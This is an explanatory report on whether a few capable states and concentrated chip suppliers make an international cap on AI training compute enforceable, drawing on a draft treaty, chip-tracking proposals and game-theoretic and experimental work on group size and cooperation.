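# Few Capable States, Concentrated Chip Supply and the Enforcement of Limits on AI Training

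## What a compute cap is and why the number of actors matters

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation that anyone may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. This computation, called "compute", is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Caps appeal to researchers who worry that very capable future models could do harm far outside the country that builds them. Models have so far become more capable as developers used more compute to train them, so a cap should roughly limit capability.

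Such a limit would have to bind rival states, above all the United States and China, that have little reason to take each other's word. Supporters of a cap point out that only a few states and firms can train the most advanced models, and that the chips for that work depend on a handful of suppliers, chiefly the American designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch machine-maker ASML.

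### What training a frontier model takes

A current AI model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. In training, computers repeatedly pass data through the model, measure how far the output is from what the developer wants, and adjust the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that one training run takes far more compute than one answer to one user, yet most AI compute goes to inference because there are so many users.

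*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and running models. Most of the company's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A cap on the size of a training run therefore leaves much of the work done on AI chips unrestricted, and inspectors have to distinguish a forbidden run from permitted work on the same machines.

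A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training one takes chips, a data centre, electricity and skilled people. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, each being the amount of hardware that matches one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Another site, which Anthropic and Amazon share at New Carlisle, can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. A gigawatt site takes around two years to build and costs close to $40 billion, a figure from *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own AI.

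Developers can rent chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. Even so, a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, compute and talent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and if the trend since 2020 continues, the largest runs will cost more than a billion by 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that chips account for half to two-thirds of the development cost and research staff for another quarter to half. A capable state is one whose territory holds the chips, firms and people needed to train a frontier model, and very few states currently qualify.

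### Why governments can count compute

Data, algorithms and trained models are information. Once someone publishes a training method, anyone can copy it for free, and the copy works as well as the original. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure because citation counts are a poor guide to what a researcher could build, and civil liberties limit how closely a state may watch its scientists.

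Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds one can cut off anyone else's access to it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. Frontier training needs so many chips, and so much power and cooling, in one place that the building is hard to overlook, although hidden facilities remain a worry. Most importantly, a chip has a known top speed, so the number of chips multiplied by that speed and by the hours they ran gives the most FLOP they can have performed. An inspector who knows where the chips are can therefore put an upper bound on the training that took place without reading the developer's code. Sastry and colleagues add that the chip supply chain is concentrated, which gives governments a few places to start counting.

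Compute is still only a proxy for the abilities people fear in a model. Sastry and colleagues concede that it is a rough one, and that regulators would have to move any threshold as algorithmic progress (improvements in method) cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability. Capping capability directly would avoid this problem, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

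### A cap in treaty language

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already existed when it took effect. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and runs below 10^22 would not need approval.

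The table below shows how long training runs of different sizes take. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, running at a realistic half of their top speed, reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The other columns scale these times in proportion to the number of chips, which generously assumes that large clusters lose no performance to communication between chips. The last row is the largest training run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Newer models may well have used more.

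| Size of run | Status under the draft | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | approval needed above this | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | under 2 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | ceiling for further training of old models | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | ceiling for new models | 2 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | banned | 1,000 years | 16 years | 58 days |

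The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about 1/500 of the compute that a company has already used in a single training run, and between 50 and 100 existing models had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low as a safety margin, partly against algorithmic progress, and call their numbers guesses that negotiators should revise. But a low cap is also easier to break. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, a thousand would cost roughly $31 million and could break the cap in under two weeks. A great many actors could therefore exceed it if nobody were monitoring the chips, even though very few can train a frontier model.

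Most of the draft is therefore about chips. Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into declared, monitored sites. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work. New chips would be tracked from the factory until they were installed in a declared site, which should limit the number of untracked chips, meaning AI chips whose owner or location the parties do not know. Countries outside the agreement generally could not buy the chips or the machines that make them.

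Inspectors at the declared sites would use cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work to check that nobody was training a large model. They could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, since training with current methods needs far more communication between chips than inference does. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could keep improving models under a fixed cap.

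An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. It could call for sanctions against violators, and the text allows sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres as a last resort. A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters as it left. According to the text, governments did not have the political will for any of this in 2025. The agreement is a demanding test of feasibility because its cap is low. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow training runs a hundred times larger, so a secret run that broke it would need a much larger hidden cluster.

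### Why a cap needs enforcement

Some agreements are self-enforcing. When countries choose a common telecommunications standard, each may prefer its own design, but once they have settled on one, a country that switches to another only cuts itself off. Political scientists call this a coordination problem. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, takes this example from earlier writers, who thought cooperation was much harder in situations that resemble the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does. Such situations are commonly called collaboration problems.

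A compute cap looks like a collaboration problem. Suppose two rival states have agreed to a cap, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is the ranking given by the state that chooses the row.

| | Rival keeps the cap | Rival secretly exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the cap** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Secretly exceed it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Cheating gives a state a technological lead if its rival keeps the cap (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) and stops it from being left behind if the rival cheats (2 instead of 1). Both sides therefore cheat and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by keeping the cap. A state is free-riding when it continues training while enjoying the safety that others' restraint provides.

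Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the model for every problem of cooperation, and the warning applies here, because the ranking in the table rests on what governments believe about AI. Write G for what a government expects to gain by secretly exceeding the cap, p for the extra chance of disaster that its own cheating creates, D for how bad the disaster would be, q for the chance that others catch it, and S for the punishment they would then inflict. Cheating pays when

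G > pD + qS.

With no enforcement, qS is zero. A government that puts p at 10 percent then keeps the cap only if it rates the disaster more than ten times as bad as the lead is good. That condition is easy to meet if the disaster is human extinction, and Scher and colleagues describe the incentive to cheat as illusory. If every government agreed with them, the cap would be close to a coordination problem. But a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will set p near zero, and one that expects its rival to cheat anyway may also lower p, because its own cheating would add little danger. Fear of AI can therefore support a cap only where each side is confident that the other will comply. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that some states will see an advantage in cheating and ask how others could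 detect it.

States often care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival, as well as absolute gains. An equal ceiling takes more from whichever state is ahead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

There is no world government to make the United States or China comply, so a lasting cap would have to be a self-enforcing agreement, which each party prefers to keep given the punishments the others would really carry out. Someone therefore has to raise q and S in the inequality and make the threat of punishment believable.

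### Two links, two sets of states

The small number of capable states mainly affects S and whether states can reach a deal at all. According to the small-group claim, a few actors provide a common good, or keep an agreement, more easily than many. Two governments have only one bargain to strike and one rival each to watch, and neither can hope that its own violation will go unnoticed among many actors. Scher and colleagues keep their Council small for a related reason, so that it can change the rules quickly. But the group stays small only for a time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a deal between the United States and China with no enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

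The small number of chip suppliers affects both q and whether a violation is possible at all. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that one or very few firms perform and that nobody can soon replace. If every advanced chip passes through a few such steps, monitors there can record where the chips go, and a state that breaks the cap may be unable to buy more. This method doesn't cover chips already sold, so the draft treaty needs separate measures to find them.

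The capable states, which a cap would limit, only partly overlap with the supplier states, which have legal authority over firms that are essential to making advanced AI chips. The United States belongs to both groups. China is capable, but its chip industry is still catching up, so a cap enforced through the existing supply chain would depend on firms that answer to its rival, the United States, or to American partners. Beijing could reasonably doubt that those firms would report on American chips as strictly as on Chinese ones.

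Taiwan and the Netherlands are suppliers with no frontier developer to restrain. They would lose sales and have no seat on the first Council, although the text allows for adding states later. Taiwan's participation is also difficult because Beijing claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

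Diffusion is the spread of chips, chip-making ability or training ability to more actors over time. It can make a cap harder to enforce without making it harder to negotiate, or the reverse, because the states that make advanced chips are not the same as the states that can train frontier models. If many countries learned to make advanced chips while a frontier run still cost a billion dollars, Washington and Beijing could still agree on a cap, but they would have far more factories to watch. If algorithmic progress let a thousand chips do what now takes a hundred thousand, the number of factories would stay the same, but dozens of governments would have to join the agreement.

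## Game theory: when small groups cooperate more easily and when they do not

### Olson's argument about group size

The claim that small groups cooperate more easily goes back to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued against the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act together to advance it. Olson mainly had trade unions, farm lobbies and cartels in mind. These organisations supply collective goods, which everyone in the group enjoys whether or not they contributed. A self-interested member compares the cost of contributing with their own share of the benefit, which shrinks as the group grows.

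Suppose a good costs 10 and brings a total benefit of 30, which the members share equally. In a group of two, each gets 15, so either would buy the good alone if the other refused. In a group of five, each gets 6, so nobody would buy it alone, though all five would gain by splitting the cost. In a group of a thousand, each gets 0.03, and nobody would notice whether any one member had paid.

Olson called a group like the pair "privileged", because at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone, and he presumed that such a group would get it. The five form an "intermediate" group, in which no member will provide the good alone but everybody notices who contributes. The thousand form a "latent" group, which gets nothing unless someone coerces the members or offers them a separate reward for contributing. A large group also takes more resources to organise, and it is less likely to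 contain a small subset that would gain enough to provide the good for everyone.

No government can achieve a compute cap alone. If the United States stopped its large training runs, Chinese developers could continue theirs. The two leading states therefore form an intermediate group at best, and Olson wrote that such groups "may, or equally well may not" get the collective good. He compared them to the few big firms in an oligopoly, which would all profit from higher prices but often fail to agree on market shares.

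Olson thought cooperation depended on whether members could notice each other's contributions, not just on how many members there were. A group could make this easier, he recognised, by publishing who had contributed. Inspectors who track chips would make compliance with a cap visible in the same way, and could keep ten or twenty states from becoming a latent group. He also expected groups whose members have very unequal stakes to do better than groups of equals, though members with small stakes tend to leave the burden to those with large ones. Under a cap, the United States and China would give up the most and probably pay for most of the inspections, while some 190 other governments would benefit from whatever safety resulted.

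### Why numbers matter between states

Unlike union members, states have no government above them. *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985), which introduces a collection of essays on how states cooperate anyway, gives three reasons why cooperation is harder with more players.

One reason small groups cooperate more easily is that they have fewer relationships to manage when they bargain. Five governments form ten pairs, and twenty form 190. Oye contrasted the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to find a way out, with the summer of 1914, when it was hard even to work out whose interests a settlement had to satisfy.

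A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, cannot control its own agencies or firms, or cannot tell cheating from compliance. If each member of an agreement capping AI training has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one such breach that year is about 10 percent with two members and about 40 percent with ten.

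Oye's third reason, probably the most important for a cap, is that punishment is harder to target in larger groups. Between two states, tit-for-tat works well because retaliation hurts only the cheater. Among twenty, a state that retaliates by ceasing to cooperate also hurts the eighteen that did nothing wrong, and they may retaliate in turn. Suppose a small state breaks a compute cap and the United States responds by resuming its own large training runs. Every other member then faces more danger from AI and has a reason to resume training too. Larger groups therefore need a punishment that they can direct at one member.

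Shrinking the group also has drawbacks. Oye pointed out that a deal among fewer states usually produces smaller gains and often harms outsiders, who may then work to undermine it. He added an exception that matters for chips. A government can open its market to one partner at a time, but a strategic embargo needs every supplier from the start, because the target can get the technology from any supplier that keeps selling. Having few suppliers therefore helps greatly.

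*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985), the closing essay of the same collection, lists the number of players as only one of three main influences on cooperation. The others are how far the parties' interests overlap and the "shadow of the future", meaning how much they value later dealings compared with what they could gain now. Axelrod and Keohane also stressed that governments bargain over many linked issues at once. A cap on AI training between the United States and China would sit alongside disputes over Taiwan and trade, and either side could use one issue to gain ground on another.

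### Barrett's limit on the number of cooperators

For some time this reasoning clashed with a result in game theory. If the same players face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care enough about the future, any number of them can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it for good after one violation. Such results are called folk theorems, and they give small groups no advantage over large ones.

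Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argued that a threat of permanent conflict is not credible. Once a violation has happened, carrying out the threat would hurt all the innocent parties. Diplomats can always meet and reopen the deal, so the innocent parties will forgive the cheat and start again, and a government that foresees this has no reason to fear the threat. Barrett therefore required that the parties who have to punish a violation must not prefer, as a group, to forgive it.

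His model has N identical states, each of which either cooperates or defects. Write z for the number that cooperate. The payoffs are

defector: bz

cooperator: −c + dz

Here c is the cost of cooperating, d is what a cooperator gains from each cooperating state (itself included), and b is what a defector gains from each cooperating state. Barrett assumed that c > d ≥ b > 0. Because c is larger than d, a state that cooperates alone has a net loss.

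When b = d = 3 and c = 4, a state that cooperates gives 3 to every state, including itself, and loses 4. A state that cooperates alone ends up with 3 − 4 = −1. If two states cooperate, each gets 6 − 4 = 2.

Under a strategy called Getting-Even, which Barrett borrowed from work on two-player games, a cheat can return to good standing only by cooperating alone for one period while all the others defect. Each punisher earns b, which is 3 here, during that period because it benefits from the cheat's effort and makes none of its own. The punishers will carry out the punishment only if 3 is at least as much as they would earn by forgiving the cheat and returning immediately to full cooperation.

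| Number of states | Each earns under full cooperation | Each punisher earns | Is the punishment credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | no |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | no |
| 5 | 11 | 3 | no |

With two states, the innocent one does better by punishing. With three, the two innocent states would each give up 5 to earn 3, so they would rather forgive, and cooperation among all three unravels because everyone can see this coming. In general the punishment is credible when b ≥ −c + dN, which rearranges to

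N ≤ (b + c)/d.

Barrett showed that gentler punishments don't avoid the limit. If only some of the innocent states defect during the penance, those still cooperating do worse than they would if everyone cooperated again, so they push for forgiveness.

Two states always pass the test in this model. For there to be a dilemma, defecting must have a higher payoff than cooperating when one other state cooperates, and that condition guarantees a limit of at least two states. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that Washington and Beijing could keep a cap by themselves, but adding even a third identical state can exceed the limit.

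The limit on group size depends heavily on the payoffs. With b = 2, d = 3 and c = 10 it is 4, but these payoffs produce Barrett's kind of prisoner's dilemma only among six or seven states, which is above the limit, so full cooperation fails. With b = d = 1 and c = 149 the limit is 150, close to the number of countries in the world in the 1980s. In the claim that small groups cooperate more easily, "small" can therefore mean two states or 150.

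Staying out of a treaty is a separate problem from breaking it. Barrett was writing during a dispute over how much punishment treaties need. Chayes and Chayes had argued that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign and that sanctions are rare and ineffective. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states comply because they sign treaties that require little of them. Barrett built a second version of his model in which every signatory complies, and found that states still free-rode by staying out.

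In that version, five states with the payoffs from the table produce a treaty with two members. Each member earns 2, and each of the three outsiders earns 6. No outsider wants to join, since it would earn only 5 as the third member. No member wants to leave, because the other would then stop cooperating and everyone would earn zero. If all five cooperated, each would earn 11. A cap that started with the United States and China could stall at two members in the same way, with both governments complying fully while the other three capable states kept training.

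### When the benefits are very large

Barrett concluded from the formula that states can sustain worldwide cooperation only when they gain little from it. The total gain from full cooperation, N(−c + dN), rises with d and falls with c, while the limit (b + c)/d does the opposite. In the 150-state example, each state gives up 149 to receive 150, a net gain of 1. With one more state, the net gain becomes 2 but the punishers still get 1, so the punishment is no longer credible.

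Supporters of a compute cap expect huge benefits because they want it to prevent a catastrophe. To see how large benefits affect cooperation, suppose b equals d, so that a state gains the same from others' restraint whether or not it restrains itself. The limit then becomes 1 + c/d. If a government gives up ten times as much by keeping to the cap as it gains from each other state's restraint, up to eleven states can cooperate. If it gives up only one and a half times as much, the limit is 2.5, so two states can cooperate but three cannot.

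If d rises above c, the dilemma disappears. Each government would hold back whatever the others did, because the danger from its own training would outweigh what it gained. Barrett thought that the industrial countries were in this position over chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A government that expects uncapped AI to kill its own citizens is also in this position. This case fits Olson's remark that groups more easily obtain goods that are very valuable relative to their cost.

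Cooperation is hardest just below that point, among governments that take the danger seriously but not quite seriously enough to stop alone. They have a lot to gain from a cap, so they would quickly forgive anyone who broke it. In Barrett's model, two such governments could still keep the deal, but three or more could not. The expected arrival of additional capable states is therefore more worrying than the extra inspection work alone would suggest.

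Some of Barrett's assumptions fit a cap badly. He treats states as identical, but the United States leads in both AI and chips. He also assumes that each state's restraint makes everyone somewhat safer, which may not hold for AI. If a single developer could cause the disaster, restraint by nine states would be worth little if a tenth did not comply. Such a cap would be more like what game theorists call a stag hunt. The hunters catch the stag only if all of them hold position, and each prefers the stag to the rabbit he could chase alone. As Oye noted, a hunter will hold position only if he trusts all the others to do so. If a government gives each of the others an independent 95 percent chance of complying, it can be 95 percent confident that an agreement with one partner will hold, but only about 63 percent confident in an agreement with nine. Small groups have the advantage here too, because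 trust is easier to establish between two governments than among ten.

Punishment would also work differently under a compute cap. In Getting-Even, the innocent states are temporarily released from their obligations while the cheat complies. Here, punishing would mean training large models, which is the danger the parties signed up to avoid. If they fear that danger, they gain less from punishing than b suggests, and even a pair might forgive the cheat, so a cap needs some penalty other than more AI training.

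### Benefits reserved for members

Barrett's limit applies to goods that nobody can be kept from enjoying. He noted that it can be less strict when a treaty also covers something members can withhold, such as trade. Governments may well be willing to stop buying a cheat's exports even if they would never bring back the original danger to punish it. Barrett credited the threat of trade restrictions with deterring free-riding on the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals.

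The economist William Nordhaus simulated climate agreements in a 2015 paper on "climate clubs". Agreements without penalties for outsiders achieved very little, but a small tariff on imports from non-members could hold together a large coalition that cut emissions deeply.

The five-state example shows why a small penalty for staying out can be enough. With b = d = 3 and c = 4, a state that joins the treaty gives up 4 and gains 3 from its own cooperation, a net loss of 1 however many others have joined. If each member also receives a private benefit worth 1.5 that outsiders don't get, joining becomes worth 0.5 to each state. All five then join and earn 12.5 each, whereas without the benefit the treaty would have had two members earning 2 each. The benefit only has to cover the net cost of joining, c − d, not the full value of cooperation.

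Access to chips is the obvious reward for joining a compute cap, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would generally deny it to outsiders. A government with few chips of its own could lose a lot by staying out, because hospitals, banks, armies and ordinary software also depend on chips. As a member, it could keep all those uses and would give up only very large training runs.

The member-only benefit works as a prize only if it really depends on membership. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so Beijing would have to believe that it would get the chips by joining and lose them only by violating the agreement. If Washington wanted to withhold the chips anyway to stay ahead, China would not get them by complying.

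Exclusion also costs the states that impose it. A supplier loses sales for as long as the exclusion lasts, and the excluded buyer will offer it good money to stop. This is a milder form of Barrett's forgiveness problem, since a lost sale does much less harm than a collapsed treaty. The problem is milder still if the supplier wants the buyer to fall behind.

The penalty also works only if the buyer has no other source of supply. Oye's point about embargoes applies strongly here, because one supplier that keeps selling, or a domestic industry that has caught up, removes the penalty for everyone who can buy from it.

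Access to chips is a risky reward for joining an agreement, because members could use the chips for forbidden training. A tariff club does not have this problem, because the trade it offers does not help members emit carbon in secret. If the draft treaty's rules on monitored sites and withdrawal failed, a chip club would have supplied defectors with the hardware they need.

### When larger groups do better

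Olson's critics have found cases where a bigger group has the advantage. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out in 1988 that some collective goods cost the same however many people enjoy them. A larger group is then more likely to contain a few members rich or committed enough to provide the good for everyone. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray showed in 2001 that a larger group can also beat a smaller one in a contest when effort becomes much more burdensome the more each person contributes. Many people making small efforts then bear less of a burden in total than a few people making large ones. This can hold even when the members divide the prize among themselves.

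Both arguments apply to some parts of a compute cap. Inspectors, satellites and research on tamper-proof chips cost roughly the same whether they protect ten countries or two hundred, and a larger group of beneficiaries might include several governments willing to pay for them. Limiting training compute is different because each additional capable state has to hold back, and no rich ally can do so on its behalf. An agreement could therefore benefit from having many countries to fund it, yet still be weakened by each new country that is able to train a frontier model.

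The political scientist Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that the supposed trade-off between a treaty's breadth and its depth arises only when the treaty binds all its members to the same policy, because the most reluctant member then drags the terms down. If members can take on different obligations, a reluctant newcomer doesn't weaken what the others have promised.

Under a cap on AI training, states could take on many different obligations. A country without frontier developers could promise only to report its imported chips, the Netherlands could promise to control sales of chip-making machines, and the United States and China could promise to limit training. The limit itself is harder to vary, since a state with a higher limit could train the model that the others had agreed not to train.

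### Two rivals and the problem of relative gains

The case for a two-state agreement has so far left out relative gains, meaning how much each state gains compared with the other. According to the realist school of international relations, governments worry about relative gains because a partner may later become an enemy. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that this worry hampers cooperation between two states, but that its effect weakens considerably once there are more than two.

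Concern about relative gains can block a deal between two states that would be accepted in a larger group. Suppose a government values a deal at its own gain minus r times the average gain of all other states, where r runs from 0 (it cares only about its own gain) to 1 (it cares only about the difference). State A is offered a deal that gives it 2 and gives state B 4. If A and B are the only states, A values the deal at 2 − 4r and refuses it when r is above one half. If there are also eight bystanders who gain nothing, the average gain of the others drops to 0.44. A then values the deal at 2 − 0.44r and accepts it whatever the value of r, because it gains less than B but more than the other eight.

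Bystanders to a compute cap would also gain some safety, which weakens the effect. If each of the eight gains 2, A refuses when r is above 0.9. The calculation assumes that A compares itself with all the others equally. If the American government compares itself only with China, the two-state case applies, however many other countries exist.

*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) is an exchange on this point. Joseph Grieco, a leading realist, objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of relative gains still shrinks as the number of states grows when he drops the assumptions Grieco had criticized.

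A decade later, Mosher (2003) challenged the result on different grounds in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*. He argued that states care about percentage gains, and that new states usually appear when an old one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. Under those assumptions, concerns about relative gains can continue to obstruct cooperation under many conditions as the number of states grows. For example, a deal that adds 10 units of power to each side is a 10 percent gain for a state that had 100 units and a 50 percent gain for a state that had 20.

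This debate hardly matters for a cap between the United States and China, because it is about how much the problem of relative gains eases when there are more than two states. Snidal himself expected relative gains to hinder cooperation most between two leading rivals, and he allowed that they may still shape cooperation when a few states dominate the system.

The two arguments can be combined. Take Barrett's pair of states with b = d = 3 and c = 4, and let each government subtract r times its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 − 2r to each. Cheating gives the cheat 3 and its victim −1, so it is worth 3 + r to the cheat, which is 1 + 3r more than cooperating. In the following period the cheat does penance, which leaves it 3 + r worse off than cooperating would. The deal holds if each government weights next period's payoff at least (1 + 3r)/(3 + r) as much as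 this period's.

| Concern with relative gains (r) | Value of mutual cooperation | Weight the next period needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two moderately jealous governments can still cooperate if they are patient. As their rivalry deepens, the gain from a deal shrinks toward zero and the deal requires more patience. In AI, patience may be harder to secure than moderate rivalry. A government that expects a secret training run to give it a lasting, decisive lead has little reason to care about the next period, because it doesn't expect its rival to be able to punish it. Governments could shorten each period with frequent inspections and quick penalties, so that any one violation brings a smaller lead.

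### What happens when nobody agrees

The number of developers also matters if there is no agreement and everyone races. In the best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

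A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting, since dropping every precaution adds only 1 to the score.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth e times s, so the gain is εse/µ. In the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until gain and cost balance, at

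s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with the number of teams because each team is less likely to be the one whose AI fails, and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues solved two other versions, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which all teams know one another's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster.

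| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 1: 2 teams | e = 1, µ = 1: 5 teams | e = 0.5, µ = 5: 2 teams | e = 0.5, µ = 5: 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability only | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

In most of the table, having fewer teams is at least as safe as having more. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, skill matters a great deal and enmity is moderate. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams usually lowers the risk, and that dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

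In these rows, knowing more about rivals never lowers the risk below its level under complete ignorance, and often raises it. Inspectors who count chips would also tell each side how close the other is, which supports an agreement while it lasts but could make a race more dangerous if the agreement broke down. However, Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

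The model is a one-shot race with no treaty and no punishment, so it does not directly show whether two states could keep a cap. But it does give them a reason to want one even when no one else is racing, because in the model two teams face a 50 percent chance of disaster when enmity is total and skill counts no more than corner-cutting.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar result from a richer model in which the danger accumulates month by month. Each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, but gets the full improvement in its chance of finishing first. Adding companies makes each one more willing to trade safety for speed. In Gan's main example, three companies race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts. They take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under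 a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap in risk to the contest for first place, or 44 percent if the danger at full speed is 25 percent, and the rest to each company ignoring the harm it does to the others. He finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. If governments behave like his companies, a cap on one government would achieve little.

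Even two players may keep racing, for reasons unrelated to the number of players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which a catastrophe would strike winner and loser alike. A player who holds back while the rival goes ahead suffers the same disaster, so the disaster does not affect the choice between moving and waiting, and both race however terrible it would be. In the cheating inequality, this corresponds to a government setting p, the extra danger that its own cheating creates, at zero.

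*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop the technology, and the danger grows as the leader moves further beyond what safety research can handle. Pausing or slowing down together can be stable, and is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, safety research is faster and the firms are more patient. But at intermediate levels of danger, racing together is also stable, so two firms with identical payoffs can settle into either pattern depending on what each expects of the other. Racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology.

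## Laboratory experiments and simulation games on group size

Models of repeated dilemmas often allow both cooperation and defection as stable outcomes, so economists have paid people to play these games in groups of different sizes.

### Groups of two to nine

Adding players to a game usually changes the payoffs too, so it is hard to tell which caused a change in behaviour. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martinez-Martinez and Normann, 2025) avoids this problem. At the University of Düsseldorf, 72 people each played 21 prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six or nine, and group membership changed each time. Players earned points at a rate of 14 if everyone in the group cooperated and 10 if nobody did. In the basic version, a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator earned 6.

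These four figures were the same for every group size, because a player's earnings depended on the share of the other members who cooperated. A player who cooperated while half of the others did earned 10, halfway between 14 and 6, whether there were two others or eight. The gain from cheating and the patience needed to resist it were therefore also the same. Each game ended at a random time and lasted a minute on average. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and the screen showed them the share of the group that was cooperating.

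Pairs cooperated 57.2 percent of the time, and the rate fell steadily with group size to 13.2 percent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three often reached full cooperation, but groups of four or more almost never did, and their cooperation nearly disappeared within a minute. Cooperation increased with practice only in the small groups, rising by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven.

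Group size mattered less when defecting earned more. In the basic version, each extra player lowered cooperation by about 3.4 points. When a lone defector earned 22 instead of 18, the drop per extra player was about 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The drop shrank because even the small groups cooperated less. Similarly, if two governments each expected a very large advantage from a secret training run, being only two might do little to help them cooperate.

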